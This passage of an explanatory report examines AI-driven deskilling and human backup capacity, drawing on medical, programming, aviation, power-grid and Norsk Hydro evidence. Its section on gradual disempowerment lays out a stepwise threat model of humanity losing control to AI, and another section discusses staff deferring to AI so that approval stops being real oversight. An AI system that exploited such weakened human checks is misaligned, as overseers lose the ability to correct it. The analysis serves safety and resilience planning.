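With such help, a new technician may repair a tool they could not otherwise have repaired. Chipmakers do not appear to have tested whether that technician could repair the next one alone. The best evidence on this comes from studies of doctors and programmers.

### Doctors who worked with AI and then without it

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the centres used the AI on some days but not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done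 without it in the three months after.

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they worked with AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After they had started working with AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without it. If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors missed adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found at least one.

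The mix of patients may have changed during the study, because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres used the freed time to examine more people from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the heavier workload could have tired the doctors. But the study counted only diagnostic examinations, and some of the extra ones replaced screening, so total workload may have risen much less.

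A change in the patients is harder to rule out. Budzyń and colleagues still found the fall after adjusting for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was missing for more than a third of patients. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a smaller share than they had found earlier without it. Both figures would be lower if the patients had fewer adenomas, or if the doctors had lost skill and the AI only partly made up for it.

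The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not fall significantly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) treats this and a similar result for another secondary measure as difficult to reconcile with real skill loss. But the study could easily have missed a fall of a fifth in advanced adenomas, because doctors found only about six per 100 examinations and the margin of error was about half that.

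Even if the effect is real, the doctors probably hadn't forgotten how to spot an adenoma. They still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, and people who stop using a skill take about six months to lose half of their trained accuracy. The doctors may have got used to waiting for the marker, or paid less attention without it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation", because doctors may spend less effort on spotting growths and more on other parts of the examination. They think this becomes unsafe if a hospital doesn't preserve the abilities it needs when the AI is missing or misleading. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant the study to generate hypotheses.

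A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling by AI in only this one study. A larger trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), then found none. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was gone. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. Their change from before AI to afterwards was not significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

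For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, so a loss as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely but a smaller one is possible. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and their first and last phases were 17 months apart on average, so ordinary progress could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was gone.

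Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. A sudden failure of a plant's AI would be more like the Polish case, because the technicians would have been using the AI until it failed.

### Programmers who learned with AI help

The doctors already had the skill being tested, whereas *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied people learning a new one. Its 52 participants were programmers who had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. All of them had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and could search the web, but only a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant, which could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

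The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap the paper reports as 17%. Everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four people in the other group did not, but the AI group was not significantly faster on average because some participants spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The largest gap in quiz scores was in debugging, which means finding and explaining errors in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and had to solve them alone. Shen and Tamkin think solving these errors taught the group without AI to debug.

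They also watched recordings of how people used the AI.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked it to write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then left all the coding to it | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Asked it repeatedly to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
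| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked it to write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The people who had the AI fix their errors learned least and were the slowest. A technician who types in an error code and receives a fix uses AI in much the same way. However, the groups were tiny and the participants chose their own approach, so people who were keener to learn may have asked better questions. The session also took about an hour, whereas a technician learns over years. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses with AI agents, which need less input from the user than the chat assistant in their experiment.

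Larger experiments with simpler tasks suggest the same. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 354 people solved fraction problems. Those who had AI help did worse and persisted less once they had to work alone. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who asked AI for help also did worse afterwards, and their results with AI overstated what they could do alone. An employer who judges technicians by repairs they make with AI could likewise overestimate their ability to work without it.

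AI can also help people learn. In a randomised trial by Reyes, students who had used AI wrote better essays without it a week later. Those who had used it to explain ideas gained more than those who had used it to produce text. In an experiment described in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), secondary school pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice but 17% worse in an exam without AI. Pupils whose AI tutor gave hints also did better in practice, and did no worse in the exam.

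### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the decline, through disuse, of a skill the learner had. Under that definition, the Polish study may show deskilling, but Shen and Tamkin's experiment cannot, because nobody in it knew Trio at the start. An employer can detect deskilling by comparing current test results with earlier ones, and practice may restore the skill. The same comparison won't identify workers who never learned the skill, because they have no earlier, better results.

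A company can miss this loss of skills for years, because repairs may keep getting faster while it happens. Suppose a tenth of a fab's technicians leave each year, and their replacements all learn to diagnose faults only with AI. Even if none of the older technicians forgets anything, the share of technicians who have ever diagnosed faults unaided falls to 59% after five years and 35% after ten. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) identifies the same problem in data on AI use, which show much more about how people apply the skills they have than about whether they are forming new ones.

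Some workers seem to have learned from the AI on the job. Yao cites a study of a call centre whose AI assistant sometimes went down. During these outages, workers who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. The result is encouraging, and it comes from a rare test of what happens when workers suddenly lose AI. But the assistant had shown them complete answers that they could reuse, and workers would learn much less from a repair instruction that gives only a part number.

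People's existing expertise may affect whether they benefit from AI assistance. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, the registration for a trial, describes two rounds of drafting three months apart. Raters judged the work without knowing who had used AI. According to Yao, only senior lawyers who had worked with AI later outperformed the control group without it. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly, which suggests that some learned from AI while others relied on it to do the work.

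Yao's study followed 10,419 users of a programming contest site over eight years. After ChatGPT's release, users whose practice looked AI-assisted, with more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick corrections, improved slightly less, by about 18 rating points, or 6% of the average gain. Yao found no significant difference among users who had also qualified for major contests that ban AI. Because Yao inferred AI use from these patterns, the study can't show that AI caused the slower progress.

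Professional software engineers are also getting a different kind of practice. Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed engineers twice, six months apart, for *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*. They describe a growing category of "supervisory engineering work", which means directing, evaluating and correcting what AI produces. Engineers in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) report that with AI they spend less time breaking problems into parts, using debugging tools and reading documentation. These findings are based on engineers' own reports of their work and don't measure skill.

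Work done with AI may still be easy for people to take over. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) summarises an experiment with 151 professional developers in which AI cut the median time for a task by 30.7%. Other developers then extended the code without AI, and were no slower or worse than those who extended code written without AI. The developers who took over had ordinary programming skills, though, so the experiment does not show what would happen after years of leaving such work to AI.

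### A second AI as the backup

If AI can diagnose and repair faults, a company might not need people as a backup, because a second AI could take over when the first one fails. Its skills would not be lost to lack of practice or staff turnover, and engineers could test it on thousands of simulated faults, each of which a technician might meet only once in a career. The second AI might well be the better backup for faults that a night crew has never handled.

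The case depends on how often both fail together. Suppose each AI fails to diagnose a share *p* of faults, and a share *β* of these failures has a cause that affects both AIs. The chance that both fail on a given fault is then roughly

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

If two AIs each miss 1% of faults for unrelated reasons, both miss only one fault in 10,000. If a tenth of each AI's misses have a shared cause, both miss about one in 925. Adding a third AI with the same weakness barely helps, since all three still miss about one in 1,000. Instead adding a technician who catches four in five of the faults that both AIs miss cuts the misses to about one in 4,600. So a fairly good technician can be a more useful backup than another excellent AI, if the technician's failures have different causes.

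Several causes can affect both AIs:

- **The same model.** Intel designed its agents so that it could copy them to other sites with little retraining. A gap in an agent's knowledge would then exist at every site, and a sister fab running the same agent could not fill it.
- **The same data.** Two very different AIs that rely on the same faulty measuring instrument may both recommend a longer etch. Two assistants trained on the same five years of error logs would both know nothing about a fault that first occurred last week.
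- **The same power or network.** Intel's higher-level agents run in the company's cloud, so an outage there could disable them all. The simpler controls that run on site might keep working.

A cyberattack can also take an undamaged backup out of use. Marks and Spencer disconnected its warehouse systems in response to the 2025 attack, and a second AI on the same network would probably have gone offline with them. In the Science Media Centre's collection, Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire raises the same problem for doctors who get used to AI and then lose it to an attack.

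Companies can reduce these risks by using a backup system with a different model, its own sensors and a separate power supply. Morrisons recovered by building a copy of its warehouse software on its own servers, separate from its supplier's. Human backups are not always independent either, because a technician who can see the plant only through the system's screens loses sight of it when the system fails, and one who learned everything from the AI may share its mistakes.

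Intel's paper gives no figures for how often its agents fail, alone or together, so outsiders cannot put numbers into the formula. The published accounts of fab recoveries do not describe an AI restarting a fab. Even if an AI diagnosed the damage perfectly, people would still have to replace the broken quartz and realign the tools until robots can do that too.

### When to stop the AI

Sometimes people have to decide whether to stop the AI itself. Suppose it recommends running a tool that a technician thinks is unsafe for the wafers. Stopping would cost $1 million, and continuing would ruin $20 million of wafers if the AI is wrong, so stopping is worthwhile if the AI has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. To judge that chance, the technician has to tell a slightly unusual recommendation from a bad one, which takes much the same skill as making a diagnosis. Someone who can't do this will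 tend to approve everything or stop the line too often.

A second AI could help by checking the first. But if the two disagree, somebody has to choose between them, and if they agree because both rely on the same faulty sensor, the check gives false reassurance. Some decisions also depend on more than accuracy. People with the proper authority should decide how much risk a plant may impose on its staff or neighbours, even if an AI estimates that risk better than they do.

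Requiring a person's approval does not guarantee scrutiny. Yao cites a study in which recruiters with a high-quality AI tool disengaged, deferred to it and stopped improving. In another, both novice doctors and experienced radiologists made more wrong diagnoses with incorrect AI advice than with no advice. Allan Tucker of Brunel University of London points out, in the Science Media Centre's collection, that someone who overrules an AI may later have to defend that decision, so agreeing can seem safer. If Intel's staff approve nearly every work order, the approval rate alone can't show whether the agents are excellent or the staff have stopped checking.

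People can also stop the wrong thing, as Ocado's staff did when they turned off the sprinklers at Andover. They had the authority and access to intervene but misjudged the state of the fire.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the worry about human backup from single plants to whole societies. They argue that people could permanently lose control of their future without any sudden takeover or hostile AI. The argument runs roughly as follows:

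1. Companies, governments and other institutions serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation.
2. As AI becomes able to do more of that work, competition pushes institutions to use it, since those that hold back fall behind.
3. People who supply less labour have less to withhold, so they lose influence over the institutions.
4. Changes in one part of society reinforce changes in another. For example, a company that needs few workers can still lobby for laws that suit it.
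5. People eventually become unable to regain their influence.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a related path in which AI displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford basic needs. Generous public payments could prevent this, but they would not address Kulveit and colleagues' concern, because people who live on such payments have no labour to withhold as leverage.

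People can have influence without working, however. Pensioners do little paid work but still have a great deal of political power in many democracies, through their votes and savings. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that today's pensioners live in states that still depend on workers and taxpayers, so their position may not show what happens when few people work.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one, and says both assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. Chipmaking gives a reason to doubt this assumption, because further AI progress depends on chips and fabs still need people, as the Samsung dispute showed. If people lost income and influence on a large scale, their resistance could disrupt the chip supply.

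The dispute also supports the claim that labour gives people influence. The workers won a share of the chip division's profits, and a company whose fabs ran without them would have less reason to offer one. Intel's paper lists "lower headcount and cost" as an expected result of smarter facilities, and Samsung's packaging line already runs with far less labour. This is good evidence that chipmakers want to need fewer people and have managed it in some places. But no wafer fab yet shows how workers fare once their employer no longer needs them.

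The record is mixed on whether people could regain a lost ability. Staff in a grid warehouse can't pick manually from the day it opens, however skilled they are. TSMC's fabs in Arizona show that a country can rebuild advanced chipmaking after losing it, but TSMC relied on experienced engineers from Taiwan. If no country had kept such engineers, rebuilding would probably have been much slower.

Factories provide little evidence about the later steps of the argument, which concern governments and whole societies. The court and the labour minister who intervened in the Samsung dispute still had considerable power over one of the world's most automated industries. If a fab ran unmanned for ten years, that would show that a company could do without production workers, but not that its government had stopped listening to voters.

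## Practices that kept people able to take over

A technician who can diagnose a fault without AI still needs a way to act on the diagnosis, such as a valve that turns by hand, and a record of what the plant was doing before it stopped. Most of the evidence on which practices preserve skill, access and records comes from airlines, power grids, chemical plants and an aluminium company, because fabs and warehouses rarely publish their own tests.

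### Refresher training

The simplest way to preserve a skill is to have people repeat the task before they forget it. In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, Frank and Kluge (2018) compared three kinds of refresher in experiments with 240 engineering students. The students learned to start up a simulated plant that separates waste water into clean water and gas. They had to set valves and heaters in at least 13 steps, in the right order and at the right moment, within three or four minutes.

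A week after two hours of training, three-quarters of the students had a refresher of about half an hour. A week after that, all the students had to start the plant again without help. In the refresher, the practice group started the plant four times with the manual available. The skill test group had one attempt, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on it. The mental rehearsal group did exercises, such as putting the steps in order and finding mistakes in a written procedure, but did not run the plant.

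The table shows students' mistakes at the retest as a share of the mistakes they could have made. At the end of training, the group averages had been between 11% and 27%.

| Start-up procedure | Practice | Skill test | Mental rehearsal | No refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of steps | 26% | 39% | 42% | 53% |
| Last steps depend on a temperature | 35% | 60% | 60% | 67% |
| Two sequences at once | 35% | 48% | 43% | 64% |

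Across the three experiments, practice led to significantly fewer mistakes than the skill test, which did no better than mental rehearsal. When students handled two sequences at once, those who had practised produced 67% as much gas as at the end of training, and those without a refresher produced 9%. Both figures exaggerate the decline somewhat, because they compare the first attempt at the retest with the best of four attempts after training. For the temperature-dependent procedure, the three refreshers taken together did not significantly reduce mistakes.

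Students without a refresher also paid less attention to the rest of the plant. They were supposed to check a tank's level every 50 seconds. In the experiment with a fixed order of steps, their average fell from 1.9 checks out of three to 0.3, while the practice group's fell only from 1.8 to 1.2. People struggling to remember the next step probably have little attention left to notice a second fault.

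Frank and Kluge's results support practice more than skill tests as a refresher, although they suggest that skill tests may be the most worthwhile because they take less time. Both refreshers took about half an hour, but students practised in groups of four, while each skill test required an experimenter to work with a single student. However, the practice group had four attempts and a manual, so its advantage may come more from repetition than from the method.

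Two half-hour refreshers a year for 100 technicians would take only 100 hours of their time, plus a trainer and a simulator. But all the students were beginners and the gap was just two weeks, so the experiments don't show how often an experienced technician needs a refresher. The meta-analysis found that people lost half their trained accuracy in about six and a half months, which suggests that once a year is not often enough for a task nobody otherwise performs.

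Tests in real workplaces are rarer and smaller. *What should I do now?* describes two in the chemical industry. In one, 24 trainee technicians rehearsed emergencies in virtual reality, and afterwards made fewer errors and responded faster. In the other, 45 people took part in three game-like sessions on teamwork skills at work, and used those skills more afterwards. Some of that improvement may have come from taking the same assessment twice.

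Airlines also use simulators to keep pilots able to take over. Under the standard US rules, captains take a flight check or a simulator course about every six months. The content of the training matters as well as its frequency. In a 2013 experiment, Casner, Geven and Williams gave airline pilots emergencies such as a stall or an engine failure. The pilots responded well when an emergency came in the way they had practised it, but much less consistently when it came as a surprise. A fab that announces its drill a month ahead and always simulates the same power cut may therefore learn little about how staff would cope with a real one.

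### Doing some of the work by hand

Pilots can also practise during ordinary flights. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines that errors in manual handling had increased, and encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand in suitable conditions. It published fuller guidance in 2022. Since 2019 it has required simulator training in tasks such as flying an arrival by hand and recovering from a stall.

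Flying by hand on a quiet, clear day costs an airline almost nothing, but it gives the crew more to do, so the FAA recommends it only in suitable conditions. The guidance for routine flights is not binding, and in 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA was poorly placed to know how often airline pilots flew by hand.

There is some evidence that this kind of practice works. In a 2016 study, Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Recent practice mattered more than total experience, and short-haul pilots, who land far more often, generally flew more precisely than long-haul pilots. The researchers did not assign pilots to more or less practice, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. The study also measured control of the aircraft, which pilots tend to retain better than navigation and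 diagnosis.

Toyota has kept some manual work for a different reason, to help workers understand production well enough to improve it. Bloomberg reported in 2014 that Toyota had set up about 100 workspaces in its Japanese factories where people did jobs that machines usually do. At one plant, workers hammered glowing metal into crankshafts. Mitsuru Kawai, the veteran manager in charge, argued that people who only feed parts into a machine cannot improve it, because they don't understand what it is doing to the metal. Toyota said that lessons from the manual work had helped it cut waste in crankshaft production by about 10% and greatly shorten the automated line.

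Toyota reported these results itself, and they concern improvements to machines. It did not show that its workers could keep up production if the machines stopped, and a few people working by hand clearly could not. The manual lines may still help with diagnosis, because someone who has felt how metal behaves at the wrong temperature is more likely to recognise the problem when it occurs in a press. Toyota has to pay for slow, skilled work that a machine could do more cheaply, though it can sell the parts.

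No one can etch a wafer by hand, so a fab cannot copy Toyota directly. It could copy the airlines by having technicians diagnose some faults before they see the AI's answer. That would take a few minutes per fault and produce a record of how often the technicians were right. If the Polish colonoscopy study is right, working without AI on some days may not be enough to preserve their skills.

### Switches that people can reach

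On 23 December 2015, attackers took control of computers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. The attackers also wiped computers and disabled devices that carried commands to the substations, so the control rooms could not close the breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and the companies restored power within about six hours. More than two months later, workers still had to operate some breakers by hand.

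The crews could do this because the breakers had manual controls, the substations were within driving distance, and enough people knew which breakers to close and in what order. American specialists pointed out at the time that many power systems in the United States had no manual backup, so the same attack might have caused a longer blackout there. The less modern grid was easier to recover, though it may well have been worse in other ways.

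This is strong evidence that manual controls can work in a real attack. But the breakers were undamaged, and closing one takes minutes. A technician who reaches a stopped etch tool still has to restore its vacuum and requalify it, and a grid warehouse may have no equivalent of the breaker.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and three other federal bodies advise operators of critical infrastructure to practise running their equipment by hand. They also recommend testing standby systems, software backups and "islanding", which means running part of a system cut off from the rest. The advice appears in CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment). It gives no schedule for the tests and no estimate of their cost.

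In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), nine agencies from seven countries warn that operators who rely too much on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it and may miss safety problems that the AI misses. To address this, the agencies recommend educating staff about AI. In July 2026, CISA and its partners followed with a six-step guide to isolating control systems during a cyberattack. They want companies to build in points where they can cut the connection and still deliver essential services, Plumb (2026) reports in *CISA unveils a six-step blueprint for isolating critical infrastructure during cyberattacks*.

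All of this advice comes from agencies that see many attacks, not from measurements of how well operators perform when they have prepared. It is also easier to follow in a new plant than in an old one, because an engineer can add a manual valve to a drawing for little money, but adding one to a running plant may mean stopping production.

### Why backup systems don't keep people in practice

Pharmaceutical companies instead try to keep the automation from stopping at all. Rodríguez García and colleagues found that some of them keep three copies of their warehouse systems, one on a local machine, one on a company server and one in the cloud. Their warehouses have two connections to the power grid, batteries and diesel generators, as well as network links from two telecoms companies and a backup mobile connection.

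Two links fail together far less often than one fails alone. If each link is down for 20 hours a year and the failures are unrelated, both are down for less than three minutes a year. The real figure will be higher, because one digger can cut two cables in the same trench. A power cut can also take out a network link, and Rodríguez García and colleagues warn that a failure of either the power or the network can make the other useless.

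Such backups protect the automation but give people no practice in working without it. Staff would work offline for 20 hours a year with a single link, but would need more than 20 years to get one hour's experience with two. Making the failure much rarer is a real benefit, but most of the people on duty when both links do fail will never have handled such a failure, according to the formula for rare failures and staff turnover.

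Like a second AI, duplicates can share a fault. If software immediately copies every change to the backup, a corrupted stock record appears in all three places. The aluminium company Norsk Hydro was able to rebuild after its 2019 attack because it had a backup system separate from its main IT platform, according to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*. A separate backup is safer, but its data is older, so somebody has to re-enter any changes made since the last copy.

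A second power connection and a generator are expensive, and the generator needs fuel and regular tests. Many warehouses have backup power only for a short outage. Pharmaceutical companies have more reason to pay because spoiled or missing medicines can harm patients. The evidence that their precautions work is limited because it comes from interviews about how the companies have equipped their buildings, not from comparing outages.

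MIT's *Key Vulnerabilities in The Warehouses of The Future* recommends the same three copies, along with a manual fallback for a complete failure. In a grid warehouse, where people can't reach the goods, the copies may be the only practical protection. In a warehouse with aisles, a company can have both, but the better the copies are, the more deliberately it has to practise the manual work.

### Norsk Hydro's paper orders and pensioners

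The ransomware attack on Norsk Hydro produced an unusually detailed public record of a large manufacturer working without its computers. Hydro had about 35,000 employees and 170 plants. BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* reports that the attack disabled 500 servers and 2,700 PCs on 19 March 2019. The company took its whole network offline, refused to pay and rebuilt its systems. Halvor Molland, its head of communication, said most of the group had to manage without them for six to eight weeks.

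Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022) point out in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* that the attack did not directly affect the systems that controlled the machines. Most factories could therefore keep running for a while, but they had lost their order books and customer lists. So the case mainly tests whether people can work without business records, as at Morrisons, and only in places tests whether they can run machines by hand.

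Hydro said four of its five business areas produced close to normal volumes through labour-intensive manual work. These four mined and refined raw materials, made aluminium, rolled it into sheets and generated power. The fifth, Extruded Solutions, which pushes hot aluminium through shaped dies to make parts such as window frames, had much more trouble. The figures in the table come from Reuters' *Hydro products unit running at 50 percent after cyber attack* (2019), updates by Hydro (2019) and Argus Media (2019).

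| Date in 2019 | Extrusion and tubing units | Building Systems unit |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March | 50% for Extruded Solutions as a whole | Included in the 50% |
| 26 March | 70–80% | Almost at a standstill |
| 28 March | 80–85% | 40–50% |
| About 1 April | 85% | About 60% |

The extrusion units regained most of their output within about a week, long before the computers were back. Building Systems took longer, probably because its customers order many different parts that have to fit together, while a smelter makes large amounts of a few standard products. Food and fashion at Marks and Spencer differed in much the same way.

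Extruded Solutions sold 333,000 tonnes in the quarter, compared with 362,000 a year earlier, according to Hydro's *Operational and market update, first quarter 2019* (2019). It had planned to sell somewhat less anyway. If it ran at half its normal rate for the first week and at 80% for the rest of March, it lost nearly five days' output, or about 19,000 tonnes of the 29,000-tonne drop. The attack eventually cost the whole company around NOK 800 million, or roughly $90 million.

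Individual plants fared very differently. The welded-tube plant at Lichtervelde, Belgium, ran almost as normal. Its sales manager distrusted the IT system, so he printed all the orders every Monday for a ring binder. The attack came early on a Tuesday, when the printout was only hours old. At Hamburg, staff had printed lists of 16,000 spare parts months earlier as part of an emergency plan. Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack* describes the plan as a life-saver for the site.

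The plant at Cressona, Pennsylvania, with 1,180 employees, suffered the worst damage. Hydro has more than 50,000 dies, and workers used software to identify which one to take off the shelf. The technicians still knew how to run a press, just as the pickers at Morrisons still knew how to pick, but without the orders they didn't know what to make. Employees phoned customers and asked them to resend their orders, the plant manager set up old computers from storage to print them, and salespeople carried the printouts to the factory floor.

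A third response was to replace the software quickly. At Tønder in Denmark, the local IT team bought a server and 25 PCs, wrote a new system for the factory floor and installed it at four tubing plants. This restored automation, but it still relied on people who understood how the plants worked. A company that had moved all its IT staff to a distant head office might not have managed it.

Hydro is also a rare case with direct evidence of a lost manual skill. Molland told the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority that the company had automated some machines so thoroughly that "nobody in the workforce had experience of running them manually". Retired employees came back and offered to help. The workforce probably lost the skill through turnover, because the retirees' successors never learned it, rather than through individuals forgetting. Molland said that Hydro had also removed "a few too many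 buttons" from its plants, and that it made sense to put some manual controls back.

Accounts differ on what the pensioners did, possibly because they did different jobs at different plants. Briggs (2019) writes in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* that they knew the old paper system, while BloombergQuint describes pensioners at Magnor in Norway printing and sorting orders. Molland thought newspaper headlines about pensioners saving Hydro went too far, and the company has not published how many machines the pensioners ran or how much those machines produced.

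Calling back retired staff is cheap but works only for a generation or so. Those who returned in 2019 had worked there before automation. In 20 years, retirees will have spent their careers with automation, so Hydro would have to teach the manual skill to current workers while someone still remembers it.

Rules and rehearsals also helped. Norwegian regulations require hydropower plants to keep their systems separate from a company's IT, and Hydro's power plants escaped the attack. Hydro had also practised for a cyberattack, though not one this large, and had emergency plans for individual plants. Jeffries and colleagues concluded that manual operation and offline documents were critical in limiting the damage. They recommend training staff for loss of control, when commands no longer work, and loss of view, when screens no longer show what the plant is doing.

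A weekly printout would be far less useful in a fab. If a lot takes 60 days to go through 1,000 steps, it completes a step about every 90 minutes, so much of a printed list would be out of date within two hours. The fab would need an offline copy that software refreshes every few minutes, along with the current settings of every tool.

### What fabs and warehouses have tried

| Practice | What it preserves | Best evidence from elsewhere | Evidence from fabs or warehouses |
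|---|---|---|---|
| Refresher training | Skill | Experiments, mostly with students | None known |
| Routine work by hand | Skill | Simulator tests of pilots | Fab technicians who do maintenance by hand have restarted damaged fabs quickly |
| Restart drills | Skill and coordination | Hydro's response in 2019 | TSMC's fast recoveries, though rivals were about as fast |
| Manual controls and access | Access | Ukraine's power grid in 2015 | Morrisons' staff could still reach the goods |
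| Duplicate systems | The automation itself | – | In use in pharmaceutical warehouses, with no published results |
| Offline records | Knowledge of orders and stock | Hydro's plant at Lichtervelde | None known, but Morrisons lost days without them |
| Recalling retired staff | Skill and knowledge | Hydro in 2019 | None known |

In fabs, the best-supported practice is having the fab's own staff do routine maintenance. The evidence comes from the Berkeley study and from recoveries after earthquakes. Neither is an experiment, and outside engineers helped in many of the recoveries.

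For warehouses, the clearest lesson from Morrisons and Ocado is that drills help only if staff can reach the goods. A company choosing between a grid and shelves could weigh the loss of manual operation against the grid's savings in space and labour.

Offline records are the most promising practice to borrow. They cost very little and helped a lot at Lichtervelde, and the Morrisons case shows how badly a warehouse can need them. A warehouse with random storage could print its stock list every night, or save it to a laptop that never connects to the network. For fresh food, it might have to do this several times a day.

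Sequencing lots by hand remains untested. A fab could test it without stopping production by having control room staff choose the next lot on paper for an hour while the software keeps running. Comparing the two sets of choices would show how much longer people take and how often they would have broken a time limit between steps. The test would give staff practice in choosing lots, but not in working without reliable screens.

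### Why companies may practise too little

Even a cheap practice competes with production, because a drill costs money on a known date but helps only if the automation fails for long enough. The following example uses invented numbers for a warehouse with aisles.

Suppose the warehouse loses $1 million for each day it is fully stopped. A long outage lasts ten days and happens once in 20 years on average. Staff without practice could handle 20% of normal volume by hand, and staff who take part in four half-day drills a year could handle 50%. Each drill costs $40,000 in wages and lost output. The drills pay for themselves if

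*C* < *p* × *T* × *L* × *g*,

where *C* is their yearly cost, *p* is the chance of a long outage in a year, *T* is its length in days, *L* is the loss per day of a full stop, and *g* is the extra share of normal volume that practice allows. Here the drills cost $160,000 a year and avoid an expected loss of 0.05 × 10 × $1 million × 0.3, or $150,000. They are slightly too expensive. They would break even if a long outage came about once in 19 years.

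Fewer drills may be better value. If two drills a year let staff handle 45% instead of 50%, the drills would cost $80,000 and avoid an expected loss of $125,000. The company should hold only two.

A company may hold fewer drills than would be best for everyone, partly because some of the benefit goes to others, such as shops that would have had empty shelves. If the four drills would also save customers $2 million in a long outage, or $100,000 a year on average, they are worth $250,000 a year in total. The company counts only its own $150,000 and decides against them.

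Insurance can also weaken the financial case for drills. If an insurer covers half of the loss, the two drills save the company only $62,500 a year, which is less than they cost, unless the insurer lowers the premium for companies that practise. Marks and Spencer's insurers covered about three-quarters of what it spent as a result of the 2025 cyberattack. But Hydro's insurance had paid only $3.6 million towards a loss of more than $60 million when BloombergQuint reported on its recovery, so a company can't count on a large payout.

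The manager who approves the drills may never see the benefit. Four drills a year cost $480,000 over three years, and there is an 86% chance of no long outage in that time. A manager whose bonus depends on yearly costs has a good reason to cancel the drills. Warehouses that rehearse only once a year may be making this choice without calculating the costs and risks.

Spare staff are harder to justify than drills. Five extra technicians at $80,000 each cost $400,000 a year. If they raised manual capacity by the same 30 percentage points, a long outage would have to happen about once every seven or eight years for the added capacity to cover their cost. They also look idle on normal days. The employer can reduce that cost by giving them useful work that keeps them in practice, such as the maintenance that operators did at the Berkeley fabs.

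The same calculation can favour much more practice in a fab. If a stop costs $10 million a day and a serious one happens every ten years, drills that shorten the recovery by one day are worth $1 million a year. This may be part of the reason TSMC holds so many exercises. In a grid warehouse, *g* is zero for picking by hand, so the company would do better to spend the money on duplicate systems, fire protection or a second site.

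It is therefore hard to say how many companies practise too little. Some may have judged correctly that a long outage is too unlikely to prepare for. Others have probably never estimated *g*, which is the hardest of these numbers to guess. A company can measure it by switching to paper for half a day and counting the orders it ships.
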